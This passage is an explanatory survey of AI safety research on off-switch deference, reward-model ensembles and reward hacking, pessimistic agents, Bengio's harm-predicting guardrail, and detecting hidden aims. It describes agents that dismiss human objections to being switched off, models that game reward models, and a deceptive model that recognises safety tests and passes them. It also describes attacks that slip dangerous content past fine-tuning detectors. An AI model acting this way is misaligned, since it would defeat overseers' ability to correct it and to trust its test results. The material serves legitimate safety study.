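Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that an agent that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, because pressing it would only prevent something good, as in the toddler's car. The critics are concerned about an agent that has learned the wrong thing. If the paperclip AI considers only goals of the form "paperclips in colour X", more evidence makes it surer of the colour but never makes it doubt that it should make paperclips. In the formula above, 1 − p falls to zero, so the AI treats any human objection as a mistake.

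Both sides agree that a badly chosen set of possible goals is dangerous. Defenders see this as a general difficulty in learning human values that designers may be able to overcome. Critics wanted an off switch as a backup in case designers fail. The critics are right on this narrower point, because deference that depends on learning the right goal cannot protect against failure to learn it. Goal uncertainty could still make an agent safer while it is learning if the true goal is among those it considers.

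Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring. Giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less if each can see things the other cannot.

An alternative is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, including deference, preserving access to the off switch, and truthfulness. It ranks them strictly, and the ordinary task reward is only one of the five. Being confident about the task therefore gives the agent no reason to ignore the switch. Designers then have to specify or learn the higher-ranked objectives well enough.

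### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models already face a practical version of the problem of uncertain goals. During reinforcement learning, they score a language model's answers with a preference model, also called a reward model, which only imperfectly represents what people want. With enough training, the scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

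Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The invented example below uses three reward models and subtracts half the variance from the mean.

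| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fools two models | 5, 5, −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fools all three | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

The cautious rules correctly prefer the plain answer to the one that fools two models. No rule catches the answer that fools all three.

Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. It labelled the training data, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked the best. With clean labels, the chosen answers scored about 30% higher than those picked by a single reward model, and with noisy labels about 75% higher. The two cautious rules showed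 no over-optimisation, but taking the mean of the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy.

Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

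Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results using human preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On a summarisation task, when a single reward model picked the best of many candidate summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining. Separate pretraining is expensive, but it made the members' errors more varied.

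Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors, and training against the ensemble reinforced habits that all its members rewarded. About 8% of the answers in the preference data used a list format, but after training, roughly half of the model's answers did. In summarisation, training doubled the length of the summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that says less contains fewer errors.

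Eisenstein and colleagues explained that training can push a language model towards outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suggested that MC dropout may fail similarly. A deep ensemble had already failed in this way on the "two moons" problem.

### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that an ensemble's scores alone cannot identify errors that all its members share. Each score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the true quality were lower by any amount and every model's error were higher by the same amount, the scores would not change. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a good answer from one that every model overrates.

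Adding more models does little to reduce correlated errors. If J models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth

effective number of independent models = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and 100 models are still worth fewer than two.

Searching more candidates for a high score makes the remaining error more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab bounded the average amount by which the ensemble overrates the answer it selects. Apart from any constant error for the question, the bound is √(2v log K) for K candidates, where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. With v = 1, the bound rises from 2.1 for ten candidates to 4.3 for 10,000. They conclude that finding shared errors requires either further assumptions or an outside check, such as a program that verifies answers. Eisenstein and colleagues'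 results illustrate the need for independence, since an evaluator that had not trained on the same preference data revealed more reward hacking than one that had.

More recent work has refined the methods without removing this limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β log( average of exp(−reward/β) )

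A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how pessimistic to be. If all the reward models give the same score, the formula returns that score whatever the value of β.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three small output layers on one shared model worked about as well as three full reward models. Sharing a model saves a lot of computation but removes the variety in pretraining that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combined disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement between human annotators, and reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though in simulated control tasks rather than language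 models.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that training a reasoning model more conservatively on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking when the model later learns from new experience. This is contrary to the usual assumption that keeping a model closer to its starting point makes it safer in the later stage.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model, including one that used MC dropout. None was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the underlying language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to judge answers. The gains from using larger models tailed off, which the researchers attributed to larger models being more overconfident. They did not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

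OATML now also works on this problem, which Gal's thesis set aside. A paper on OATML's publication list, by Ye, Melo and colleagues including Gal, cites reward hacking as a reason to estimate uncertainty in models that check each step of a mathematical argument. Its method, CoT Entropy, measured that uncertainty better than existing methods and made the checking more robust.

### Pessimistic agents

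Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more general kind of caution in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a posterior over possible models of the world. It adds the most probable models to a set, in order, until their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result within that set.

Suppose three world models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

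| Plan | Model 1 (0.80) | Model 2 (0.15) | Model 3 (0.05) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 8 | −50 | 6.7 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |

An ordinary agent picks the bold plan because it has the higher average. With a threshold of 0.90, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and also picks the bold plan. With a threshold of 0.97, it must also consider the third model, so it picks the careful plan. The pessimistic agent can also hand control to a mentor, such as a trusted person.

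Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented kind of event, and its designers don't need to list the bad events in advance. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. This result goes further than the off-switch game because the agent stays cautious about unprecedented outcomes even as it stops asking.

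The guarantee assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, which is false for the paperclip AI. It also assumes computing power that no real system has. The agent avoids only unprecedented events, so it may repeat a harm that has happened before. An agent that avoids everything new, however, may be of little use for research. Robust imitative planning applied a related idea on a small, practical scale, using a worst-case rule in simulated driving.

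### Bengio's cautious predictor

Yoshua Bengio has proposed separating the uncertain predictor from the agent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail only has to predict whether the action will cause harm, and Bayesian methods are better suited to that than to working out why the agent proposed it.

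A simple average over theories could miss a serious risk. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance of harm, and a rival has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance. The average is 5.9%, which would pass a 10% limit. Bengio and colleagues instead select the theory for which

posterior probability × predicted chance of harm

is highest. The products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the guardrail selects the rival theory, adopts its estimate of 50% and blocks the action.

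This estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true theory's whenever the true theory has the highest posterior probability. The selected theory's product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior probability is no larger, so its predicted chance of harm cannot be smaller. With enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory should eventually have the highest posterior probability, provided it was among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues also derived a bound for data that are not independent, which is closer to the situation of an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

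*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and other colleagues, extends the idea to a "Scientist AI". This system would generate theories to explain its observations and would answer questions with calibrated probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. Training it to explain the world rather than to please people is meant to remove the incentive to deceive.

The proposal depends on a good approximation to a posterior over theories of the world, and researchers have struggled to approximate posteriors over the weights of much simpler models. Even a close approximation can mislead if the prior is poor, as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did on corrupted images. Someone also has to define harm in terms the predictor can apply. If the definition covers only physical injury, the guardrail won't stop an agent from emptying a bank account. A guardrail strict enough to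 prevent rare disasters may also block so many harmless actions that companies turn it off.

The predictor might also acquire goals. Developers could turn it into an agent by connecting it to a planner, and a system that predicts what people write must model people who have goals and sometimes lie. Bengio's proposal is the most direct attempt to apply Bayesian uncertainty to misalignment, but it is still largely a research plan.

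### Uncertainty about a model's motives

A guardrail examines individual actions, but an overseer deciding whether to deploy a model also wants to know its goals. The model's uncertainty about its answers is not enough to determine them. In the pedigree example, the model has little uncertainty about the breed, but the website's users should be uncertain about why it output "spaniel".

An overseer can also use Bayes' theorem to estimate whether a model is deceptive, but the result depends on how a deceptive model would behave. Suppose the overseer initially gives a 5% probability that a model has a hidden aim. If a model without one always passes a safety test, and a model with one passes each test 90% of the time, then after 50 passes in a row the probability of a hidden aim falls to about 0.03%. But if a model with a hidden aim can recognise tests and always passes them, the probability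 stays at 5% however many such tests it passes.

Watching for unusual behaviour has a similar weakness when someone is trying to avoid detection. Davies, Winsor and colleagues, including Gal, demonstrated this in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a paper about misuse from OATML's list. They attacked safeguards that inspect the examples people use to fine-tune a company's language model. Their attacks transmitted dangerous information through small variations in wording or meaning between harmless answers. Each example was innocuous and had low perplexity, meaning that a language model would assign its wording a high probability, so a detector that judged examples one at a time had nothing to flag. The attackers in that study were people, but a model trying to hide its aims could in principle exploit the same weakness.
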